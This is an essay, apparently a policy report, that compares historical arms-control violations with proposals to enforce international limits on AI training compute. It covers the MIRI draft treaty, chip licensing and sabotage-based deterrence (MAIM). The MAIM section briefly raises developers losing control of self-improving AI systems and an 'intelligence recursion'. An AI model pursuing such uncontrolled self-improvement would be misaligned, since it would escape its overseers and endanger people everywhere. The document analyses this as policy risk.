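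The Obama administration relied on diplomacy. In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies and began research on a missile of its own. NATO endorsed the accusation a year later. The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019, Russia suspended its own obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. This was mainly a restorative response, and it took more than five years from the accusation. But China, which had never joined the treaty and had many missiles of this kind, gave the United States another reason to leave.

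| Case | Violator's gain | Response | Type of response | Did compliance return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1935–36 | A large army, an air force and a western border it could fortify | Protests, a British naval deal, later rearmament | None at first, then restorative | No |
| Japan, 1934–41 | Freedom to build, and a brief improvement in the naval balance | Higher treaty ceilings, then a much larger American fleet | Restorative | No |
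| Soviet biological weapons, 1973–92 | A huge secret capacity to make them | Accusations, private pressure, site visits | Political | Partly, after the Soviet Union collapsed |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–89 | Cheaper warning of attack, had it been finished | Refusal to sign a new strategic treaty | Political, with a real cost to Moscow | Yes |
| Russia's intermediate-range missile, 2014–19 | New missiles that could reach much of Europe | Restrictions on two companies, then withdrawal and American missiles | Mostly restorative | No |

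### Too weak or too reluctant?

Germany is the clearest example of a violator whose enforcers had the strength to act but not the will, though France could not readily use all of its strength. When German troops entered the Rhineland in 1936, Gamelin could either start a large mobilisation, which was out of proportion to the offence, or do nothing. A small force ready to enter the Rhineland within days would have made a French response more likely.

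Political will would have achieved much less against Soviet biological weapons. Other governments did not know where most of the laboratories were, and bombing them would have risked a nuclear war. Economic pressure was also weak. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter restricted American grain sales in January 1980. The Soviet Union bought grain from Argentina and other countries instead, and President Reagan lifted the restriction the next year under pressure from American farmers. It is hard to imagine governments responding more strongly to a disease outbreak that scientists still could not explain than they did to an invasion the whole world could see.

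Greater military power would not have prevented either kind of failure. The French government would have faced the same election with a larger army, and more warheads would not have helped the United States find a laboratory or made it safe to bomb one.

Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, blamed democratic politics in an article on Soviet violations that the national security adviser sent to President Reagan in October 1983. A copy is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop argued that politicians who had staked their reputations on a treaty did not want to announce that it had failed, and that anyone who did would also have to propose a new policy to make up for the violation. He mocked the arguments that resulted. SALT II allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, and the Soviet Union was testing two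 that looked new. But under the treaty's rules, nobody could count the differences as a violation until the twelfth test, and there had been only three.

Wallop thought senators should worry about the missiles instead. He thought Senator Joseph Biden contradicted himself by accepting that the Soviet Union had broken the biological weapons convention while still supporting SALT II. The two positions can be consistent, because a government that cheats where nobody can look may still obey a limit on missile silos that satellites can count.

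It is hard to explain by strength alone why the United States succeeded over the Krasnoyarsk radar but not over Russia's intermediate-range missile, since it faced the same violator both times. The Soviet Union could not hide the radar, gained little from it, and wanted something that only the United States could give. Russia valued its missile more, and by 2014 the two governments had little to offer each other.

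### What limits American and Russian nuclear forces now?

As of late 2026, no treaty has limited the number of US and Russian nuclear weapons since New START expired on 5 February. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that it also capped launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in service, to stop either side from keeping a large reserve for a breakout. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026), Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists says the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons.

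New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect the caps (Los Angeles Times). The United States also kept to the caps, but it withheld data and notifications from Russia, a step meant to bring Russia back into compliance and easy to reverse. Thomas Wright, a former Biden administration official, called this a "zombie extension" and thought Washington should not have gone along with it (RFE/RL).

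The caps seem to have held fairly well without inspectors. American officials thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of 2024, but they had "high confidence" that it had committed no large-scale violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. President Trump nevertheless said in February 2026 that Russia was "grossly" violating the treaty.

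Russia had offered to keep the central limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. Russia can change this policy at any time. The two sides also discussed an informal six-month understanding, but American officials did not confirm it.

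Older treaties still forbid the two countries from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere or placing them in orbit, on the seabed or in Antarctica. Those treaties do not limit how many warheads either country may put on its missiles at home.

Both countries can add more warheads. The US Air Force says it is ready to put extra warheads on its 400 Minuteman III missiles, which now carry one each, if ordered to (Kommersant). Two more on each would add 800, about half the old limit. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the navy had already begun loading more missiles onto some submarines. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned that Russia could "sprint away" in such a race because it never stopped using missiles with several warheads. Russia Matters also quotes Nicole Grajewski of the Carnegie Endowment, who expects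 Moscow to keep its numbers fairly steady and compete in cheaper ways.

New limits seem distant. On 20 October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called for urgent talks but said Russia could not ignore British and French weapons (VietNamNet). AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that Trump wants China in any agreement, but that China has less reason to accept one, with more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

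### Matching weapons or shared interests?

No court or army enforced the limits on American and Soviet missiles, yet the two sides mostly kept them. One view is that each could match whatever the other built, so cheating would have gained little. The INF Treaty fits this view, because the Soviet Union gave up its intermediate-range missiles only after the United States had begun to deploy its own in Europe in 1983. Lavrov's condition fits it too. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that both countries planned their new forces assuming that neither would exceed the New START limits, and that each can add warheads fairly quickly if the other exceeds them.

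The contrary view is that the limits held because both sides wanted them. Jacobson traces the progress after 1963 to a "conceptual and political consensus" that the two sides formed while negotiating the ban on above-ground tests, and he feared in 1984 that this consensus had disappeared. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher in Moscow, told NPR that New START did a lot of good for both countries. On this view, a ceiling saves money and lets each side know what the other has, so a government might comply even if cheating would give it a small lead.

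Wallop would have rejected this. He argued that friends do not need to limit their arms and that agreeing to limits has never removed enemies' serious reasons to fight. But the superpowers could benefit from the test ban without becoming friends, as long as they disliked fallout and expense or wanted it to be harder for other countries to develop a bomb.

The ability to match a violator's weapons does not guarantee compliance. The United States could outbuild Japan and could easily make intermediate-range missiles, but this kept neither Japan nor Russia within the limits. A lack of shared interest explains these two failures better than the ability to match does, because Japan and Russia had each decided that the limit itself was against their interests.

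New START's limits held after inspections stopped, probably more because the United States could match a Russian build-up than because Russia wanted the ceiling. A few dozen hidden warheads would have gained Russia almost nothing against an opponent with about 1,500, and a large build-up would have led the United States to bring warheads out of storage. But the prospect of matching was also one reason Russia wanted the ceiling, so the two explanations overlap. Both are weaker when one side can gain a lead that the other has no time to match, as Japan briefly did at sea.

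## How would proposed agreements enforce a limit on AI training?

Proposals to limit AI training aim to prevent forbidden training or stop it partway through. They don't rely on rivals catching up afterwards, because a state that trained a far more capable AI model than anyone else had might gain a lead that its rivals had no time to match.

One of the most detailed draft treaties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher and colleagues fear that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, and they think nobody yet knows how to make it safe. They admit that governments lack the political will to sign such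 a treaty now.

### Why limit computation?

An AI model learns by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers. The total arithmetic this takes is its training compute, counted in operations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, and testing a finished model may come too late. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers nobody has thought of. Compute is a cruder measure, but an inspector can estimate it before a training run and count it during the run.

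Large runs also need thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Enforcers can therefore count the chips and withhold them. Barnard and colleagues reasoned similarly in 1946 when they based their plan on uranium, which every bomb required.

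The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on the developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, but it does not forbid training them.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Article IV of the draft bans any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. For models that already existed, the ban on further training would start lower, at 10²³, but people could keep using them.

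The limit is strict by recent standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, used about three times the permitted computation, and developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses. They set the limit below the level at which they would expect danger with 2025 methods, to leave a margin for error. The treaty's technical body could allow larger training runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

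Article V would require each state to find and register, within 120 days, every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company NVIDIA, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Clusters above that size would have to be in declared facilities open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they were and keep their private owners, but smaller clusters might have to move into them.

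Consolidating AI chips at a few known sites would help with enforcement as well as monitoring, because those sites would be easier to disable. Scher and colleagues expect this to discourage violations by making them less likely to succeed.

Articles VI and VII cover AI chips from production to use. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making them. States outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Inside data centres, inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and other checks to see whether chips were running existing models or training new ones. If the inspectors could not tell, the owners would have to switch the chips off.

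The draft also restricts research, because better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute. Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, designs for more efficient AI chips, and methods that would undermine monitoring. Each state would penalise its own researchers for forbidden work, and international officials would interview experts and place auditors in some organisations.

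Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so it may be possible to track many of them. They also cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret by default. They concede that small research efforts would be harder to notice than a large data centre, so the draft offers asylum and protection from retaliation to anyone who reports a violation.

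### Who would judge a violation?

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under a director-general would do the daily work. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately tighten the compute limits for 30 days, but keeping the change longer would need the council's approval.

Under Article XI, a state that suspected another of cheating would notify that state and the council. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the council could investigate. It could then respond to a violation by increasing monitoring, ordering the violator to give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending "Protective Actions", which can include force.

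The council would need consensus for all these decisions and for surprise inspections, and the draft doesn't require an accused member to abstain. China or the United States could therefore block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection of its own sites. Baruch and Gromyko argued about the same veto problem in 1946, and here it arises with the two states most able to break the limit.

Article XII would let any party bypass the council and take Protective Actions by itself if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence or was about to. The party could sabotage the work through cyberattacks, seize chips, or use military force to destroy AI hardware. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

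The article also tries to stop a state from using a violation as an excuse for conquest. Force would have to be proportionate and could not aim to seize territory or overthrow a government. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these terms. The draft invokes the right of self-defence, as Fox did in 1946 to avoid a vote, though how far international law allows such an attack is a separate question.

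A definition in Article II makes Protective Actions easier to justify by requiring everyone to assume that unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. An enforcer would not have to prove what a government intended. The 1946 consultants similarly wanted any national uranium mine to be illegal, whatever its purpose. But an unauthorised medical model slightly over the limit would also legally count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The requirement that Protective Actions be proportionate is the main safeguard against bombing the model's developers.

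The council would review each Protective Action afterwards, again by consensus, so it could not censure a member without that member's agreement. In practice, the United States and China would each judge their own use of force. Smaller states might reasonably see this as permission for two great powers to attack them.

A state could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters before leaving and would remain subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues recognise that withdrawal would be hard to manage and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and kept building bombs despite sanctions. A government determined to build superintelligence might similarly refuse to surrender its chips.

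### A cap and a pause button

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) proposes a simpler treaty. Its main provision bans training above an agreed amount of compute. States would also prepare emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the ban. The treaty therefore leaves much of the enforcement for governments to settle later. This might make it easier to sign, but states would still have to argue about the veto afterwards.

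Miotti and others published a more specific proposal in 2025. Its measures include inspectors at data centres, approval before training, licences for developers and switches that can disable chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements.

The "Pause Button" proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would build more of the enforcement into the chips. In one version, each chip would have a budget of operations and would stop or slow down once it had used it up. The owner would then need a new licence from a regulator. In a more secure version, a tamper-proof case would contain a second processor that monitored the chip and shut it down if a training run was about to exceed its limit.

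If a state or company broke the rules, a regulator could refuse to renew its licences, and its chips could shut down automatically. Governments could also seize illegal chips, impose fines and restrict trade. A chipmaker that exceeded its production quota might lose its licence and access to design software and factory equipment.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the $1.3 billion fine that American regulators imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. A penalty like that might worry a company that rents out computing power, but it would have little effect on a great power, which could order its own companies to ignore the regulator and might promise to cover their losses.

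### Denial or punishment?

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the two kinds of enforcement to income tax. A chip that stops at its limit is like tax withheld by an employer, which most workers never see and so have little chance to evade. A fine for an illegal training run is like a bill for back taxes, which the tax office has to collect from people who paid less than they owed.

Most of Scher and colleagues' MIRI draft relies on denial, including its provisions for force. Protective Actions must end once the forbidden work has stopped, even if the violator has suffered much less than it hoped to gain. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, which a large state could easily afford to lose. In the penalty model, a response that removes the gain without adding a large penalty deters a violator only if the violator thinks the response is almost certain. The draft therefore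 depends on the violator believing that someone would stop it in time.

Only some of these measures exist, and governments created those for other purposes:

| Measure | Denial or punishment | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Export limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines | Denial | Yes, under national laws but no AI treaty |
| A worldwide register of AI chips | Helps with both | No |
| Foreign inspectors at data centres | Denial | No, though the IAEA does similar work at nuclear plants |
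| Licences that limit a chip's use through its built-in software | Denial | No. Al Ramiah and colleagues thought in 2025 that this could be ready within a year, but would resist tampering poorly |
| Tamper-proof limits built into hardware | Denial | No. They expected this to need several years of research |
| Sanctions, fines and trade bans | Punishment | Yes, but no treaty applies them to AI training |
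| Attacks on data centres | Mostly denial | Some states have the means, but no agreement authorises their use |

Chip-monitoring hardware still seemed unready in 2026. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, wrote that the tools had to advance beyond prototypes and become strong enough to resist attacks by states. Until then, enforcement would depend on on-site inspectors. Inspections are slower and more intrusive than hardware monitoring, but the IAEA has decades of experience with them.

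Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored facilities, bringing new chips into those facilities, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They consider the first two manageable even if the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Inspectors can monitor each chip and fall back on a complete shutdown. Governments could also halt production of advanced chips if they had to, because so few factories make them.

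Finding hidden chips would become unworkable first, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings. If governments could track all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only at the start of the agreement. The longer they wait to start, the more chips they will have to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think existing proposals pay too little attention to this search.

Their analysis covers only what is technically possible. An inspector can confirm that a data centre has no power, but a government that expels the inspectors can turn the power back on. Other states would then have to cut off the electricity, the supply of spare parts or the building itself from outside.

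### Three days or ten months

If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips and started a forbidden run, the time other states had to respond would depend on the size of the run. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. If each chip achieved 40 per cent of this in practice, the centre would do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 2.9 days and 10²⁶ in about 290 days.

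| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The first row shows why the draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster would reach the ban level in two years rather than five, because they assume a faster number format and more efficient training.

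With 10,000 chips, the run would pass the banned level on the third day, while the accused government still had two days to explain itself. If the council then approved an inspection immediately, the government would have another 24 hours to let the inspectors in. By the end of the sixth day, the run would have used about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, twice the limit. The council has no deadline, however. The IAEA's Board took 454 days to go from its June 2025 finding against Iran to its September 2026 referral to the Security Council. If the council took that long to act, the run could have passed 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

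Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous, so crossing it would not in itself be a catastrophe. The useful breakout time, counted from the start of the training run, depends on how much compute a dangerous model would need, which nobody knows. If it needed 10²⁶ operations, other states would still have more than nine months to impose sanctions or prepare an attack after the council spent six days on its procedure. If the violator used 100,000 chips, those states would have about three weeks.

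These figures cover only the computation. A government would also need time to prepare the data, test the model and put it to use, just as a state with weapons-grade uranium still has to build a bomb. But the government could do some of this work in advance, and an intermediate version of the model might be useful before training ends.

Scher and colleagues accepted a fairly short breakout time. If states scrapped their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, far longer than the year that the 1946 consultants allowed their imaginary Ruritania. But everyone would then lose the AI services that run on those chips, so the draft keeps the chips and relies on inspectors to report violations and on governments to act quickly.

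### When less compute is enough

Better algorithms shorten the available time by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this compute falls by a factor of three each year, while Barnett gives estimates from three to 60.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations today, which 10,000 chips can perform in 290 days. If the requirement falls threefold each year, training the same model would take 96 days after one year, 32 after two and 11 after three. After a little more than four years, it would need only 10²⁴ operations and would no longer exceed the limit. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, the training time would fall from 290 days to less than five in a single year, and training would no longer exceed the limit after about 13 months.

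Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters. At the threefold rate, a ceiling of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

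This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed improvement to 10 per cent a year, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take about 48 years instead of four. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. Another such discovery could use up most of the safety margin with little warning.

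Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide they want to. Chips may spread too widely to track, or better algorithms may make compute limits ineffective. A developer may train a dangerous model before any limit exists. By the time governments are alarmed, the public and businesses may depend too heavily on AI to accept restrictions.

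Barnett thinks some of these changes would be much harder to reverse than others. Governments could fix a lack of deterrence if their leaders became more worried, but they could hardly undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett recommends cheap preparations now that would not commit anyone to a halt, such as tracking where chips are, keeping their production concentrated and developing tools to monitor them.

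This is a good argument for preparing early, though most of the proposals come from a small group of people who already favour strict limits. Barnett contributed to the MIRI draft, and Koopmanschap worked on both the Pause Button proposal and the 2026 survey. Other specialists might agree that chips are becoming harder to track but doubt that the benefits of a worldwide halt would outweigh the harms.

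Barnett expects that leaders who were worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would also be willing to enforce the limit abroad. This seems too optimistic, because a government may lose money and votes by restraining a domestic company, but it could start a war by attacking another country's data centre.

### What a compute limit misses

Training compute is only a proxy for danger. Two models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities, depending on their data and methods. Some models also perform better when they use more compute on each problem after training. The MIRI draft partly allows for this by letting officials test models trained below the ban level and tighten the rules if the results are worrying. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute.

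A limit based on a proxy will still forbid some harmless models and may permit a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues accept the first mistake to make the second less likely, which is reasonable if they are right about superintelligence but a large sacrifice if they are wrong.

The chips also have many civilian uses, such as running chatbots, helping companies write software and supporting medical research. Unlike a stockpile of nerve gas, a data centre is not evidence of bad intentions, and destroying one might interrupt services that hospitals or banks depend on. The draft tries to preserve these uses, but its monitoring could expose commercial and military secrets. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers, but think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would carry a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

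Trained models are harder to control because their owners can copy and keep them. A frontier model may need 10,000 or more chips to train, but Barnett notes that it can then run on only a few. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, enforcers can no longer concentrate on the largest data centres and have to control every cluster that could run it, including small ones that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

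AI systems that could do AI research would make this worse, since they might find better algorithms without any new large training run. Scher and colleagues judged in their draft that the models of August 2025 did not obviously have this ability, so people could keep using them. Barnett reported in 2026 that AI companies were racing to automate their research. Negotiators would need to check again whether existing models have this ability before exempting them.

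A violator might offer to delete its model in return for an end to sanctions, but Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training normally creates many copies, so even a government that deleted all of them could not prove it. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that would encrypt a model during training, so that it could run elsewhere only with a regulator's key. In 2025, they thought such chips were one to five years away. The encryption would not stop the developer from misusing the model on its own chips.

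An attack after training has finished does much less than one that interrupts it. It can destroy the data centre and delay the next model, but the government may already have a copy of the trained model elsewhere. The raids on Iran in June 2025 had a similar weakness, since most of the enriched uranium probably survived them, although uranium cannot be copied as a model can.

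## Could a limit on AI training be enforced against a nuclear-armed state?

The United States and China, the two states best placed to train an AI model far above an agreed limit, both have nuclear weapons. The United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation when it bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, but the United States and China would each have to fear it if they bombed the other's data centres. Both could also bear far more economic pressure than Iran or North Korea. Several writers have therefore asked whether threats of sabotage could deter them from exceeding the limit.

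### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They expected each great power to threaten to wreck the other's superintelligence project before it was finished. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack.

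Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain why rivals would fear a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists. That state might quickly invent weapons that could defeat other countries' nuclear forces, and nobody could rely on its promise not to use them. They think the most likely route to that position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could close it. The developers might also lose control of the AI, which would threaten their allies as much as their enemies.

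The threat of sabotage is plausible because AI projects are easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too big and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A rival would begin with espionage, to learn how far the project had got. It could then secretly degrade training runs. If the work continued, it could attack the data centres openly, first with cyberattacks and later with missiles or aircraft. The last step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough.

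Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want governments to tell each other the steps in advance and to open their data centres to some outside scrutiny. They also want new data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should keep discussing which projects they would not tolerate, and should avoid protecting their own so heavily that a rival panics.

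Despite the name, MAIM works quite differently from MAD. As AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out, its main threat is a form of denial rather than retaliation. A state can make that threat without advanced AI of its own. Russia, for example, has much weaker AI companies than the United States, but it has spies, hackers and missiles.

### Where is the line, and who could see it?

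AI progress has no moment as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a state could advance in steps, each too small to fight over. If AI systems do 10 per cent of the research at a leading company and their share rises by five percentage points a month, it will reach 90 per cent after 16 months, but nothing that happens in any single month will obviously justify an attack.

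Hendrycks has suggested drawing a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is about as late as the line could be drawn. A company whose AI systems already write its software would be close to crossing it, and a foreign government would have to notice the crossing and respond almost at once.

An earlier line also has problems. A model trained to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developers intend that. Its developers cannot reliably predict how good it will be or how much they can improve it after training, and a foreign spy would know less than they do.

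Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave enough time to disrupt the recursion. They also say deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, and a vague threat is much less useful when a violator can approach the line gradually without anyone seeing exactly how close it is.

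A state might also hide its AI training. Wildeford and Delaney mention underground data centres and training runs spread over many smaller sites. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, since rivals would spy on and mistrust each other even if nobody had thought of MAIM. This is a fair defence of their theory, but an enforcer still cannot stop a project it has not found.

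*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes threatening sabotage to get inspectors in. MIRI calls this circular, because the enforcer would need the inspectors to tell it when to carry out the threat. To get them in, the enforcer might have to threaten harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, which the other side would probably treat as blackmail. An attack could also end inspections, as happened in Iran.

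Wildeford and Delaney also worry that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this hardly matters, because sabotage is meant to stop a project and can ruin a training run whether or not the victim knows who did it. But a violator has to know who is objecting before it can negotiate with them. If the sabotage is secret, the violator may blame the wrong country or a software fault.

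### Why delay may not be enough

Sabotage may only slow a project. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Data centres contain different kinds of chips under different owners, who could cut the power once they noticed something wrong. The essay also describes war games in which American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides' projects without stopping them, though only a few games were played.

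*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good.

The threat of sabotage may not deter a state even if sabotage always works. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

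Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and would lose 5 if saboteurs destroyed its project. With an 80 per cent chance of sabotage, it expects a gain of 20 and a loss of 4, so it goes ahead. It would stop only if it put the chance above about 95 per cent. Iklé saw the same problem with restorative measures, under which a violator risks little beyond what it has spent. To deter the state at 80 per cent, enforcers would have to raise its loss from 5 to 25, which means punishing it as well as stopping the project.

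Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might avoid the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, because those would provoke the strongest response. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know what it intended. They also doubt that any state would go ahead against such opposition.

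These are good reasons to think sabotage would delay a rival's project. But a delay is enough for an arms limit only if governments use the time to get inspectors in or agree to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja hope they will, and expect rivals who can already damage each other's projects to be more willing to accept verification.

### The proposal to bomb data centres

The idea of enforcing an AI limit with bombs became widely known in March 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, called in *Time* magazine for an international agreement to halt the training of the most advanced models. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement defied it, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also said that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs, though he did not propose using nuclear weapons.

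MIRI's April 2025 essay recommends setting red lines much earlier in the process, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where enforcers would have more time and clearer evidence. Its draft treaty from later that year allows only proportionate attacks. Unlike both, *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that rivals will threaten attacks whether or not anyone signs a treaty.

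Bombing a large data centre in the United States or China would be extremely dangerous, even though it is an easy target in some ways because, like Osirak, it stands above ground and cannot move. China has few conventional weapons that can reach the American mainland. If it fired an intercontinental missile at a data centre in Texas, American commanders would have about half an hour to decide what to do, without knowing whether the warhead was nuclear. American bombers attacking a site deep inside China would have to get past air defences, and destroying the radars might look to Chinese leaders like the start of an attack on their nuclear forces. Building data centres far from cities would not solve either problem.

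Sabotage would be safer than missile strikes. Large data centres depend on electrical transformers that can take more than a year to replace, so damaging a few of them could interrupt training without killing anyone. But the better a state protects its projects against sabotage, the more its rivals must rely on missiles. *Against racing to AGI* warns that this would be dangerously unstable. A determined violator would want to leave its rivals in roughly that position. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could refuse to give in to MAIM by strengthening its data centres, hiding how far its AI had advanced and threatening massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines.

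### Would anyone risk nuclear war over a training run?

States have considered attacking a great power's weapons programme before. In 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy sound out the Soviet Union about stopping China from building a nuclear bomb, but Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested one the next year. In 1969, after border fighting with China, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union didn't attack, although its forces were far stronger than China's.

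An attack on a nuclear-armed state does not always lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases in May 2025 and agreed to stop after four days. A few weeks later, Ukrainian drones damaged some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia replied with conventional weapons. But these are only two cases, and neither threatened to take away something that the target's leaders thought would decide who dominated the world.

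Whether a government would risk attacking a nuclear-armed state to stop a training run depends on how dangerous it thinks the run is. Suppose its leaders consider nuclear war and an AI disaster equally bad. Roughly, an attack makes sense to them if the chance that the project would end in disaster if nobody stopped it, multiplied by the chance that an attack would stop it, is greater than the chance that an attack would start a nuclear war.

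| Chance that the attack starts a nuclear war | Chance that the attack stops the project | Chance of an AI disaster needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | More than 2% |
| 5% | 50% | More than 10% |
| 20% | 50% | More than 40% |
| 5% | 10% | More than 50% |
| 20% | 10% | No chance is high enough |

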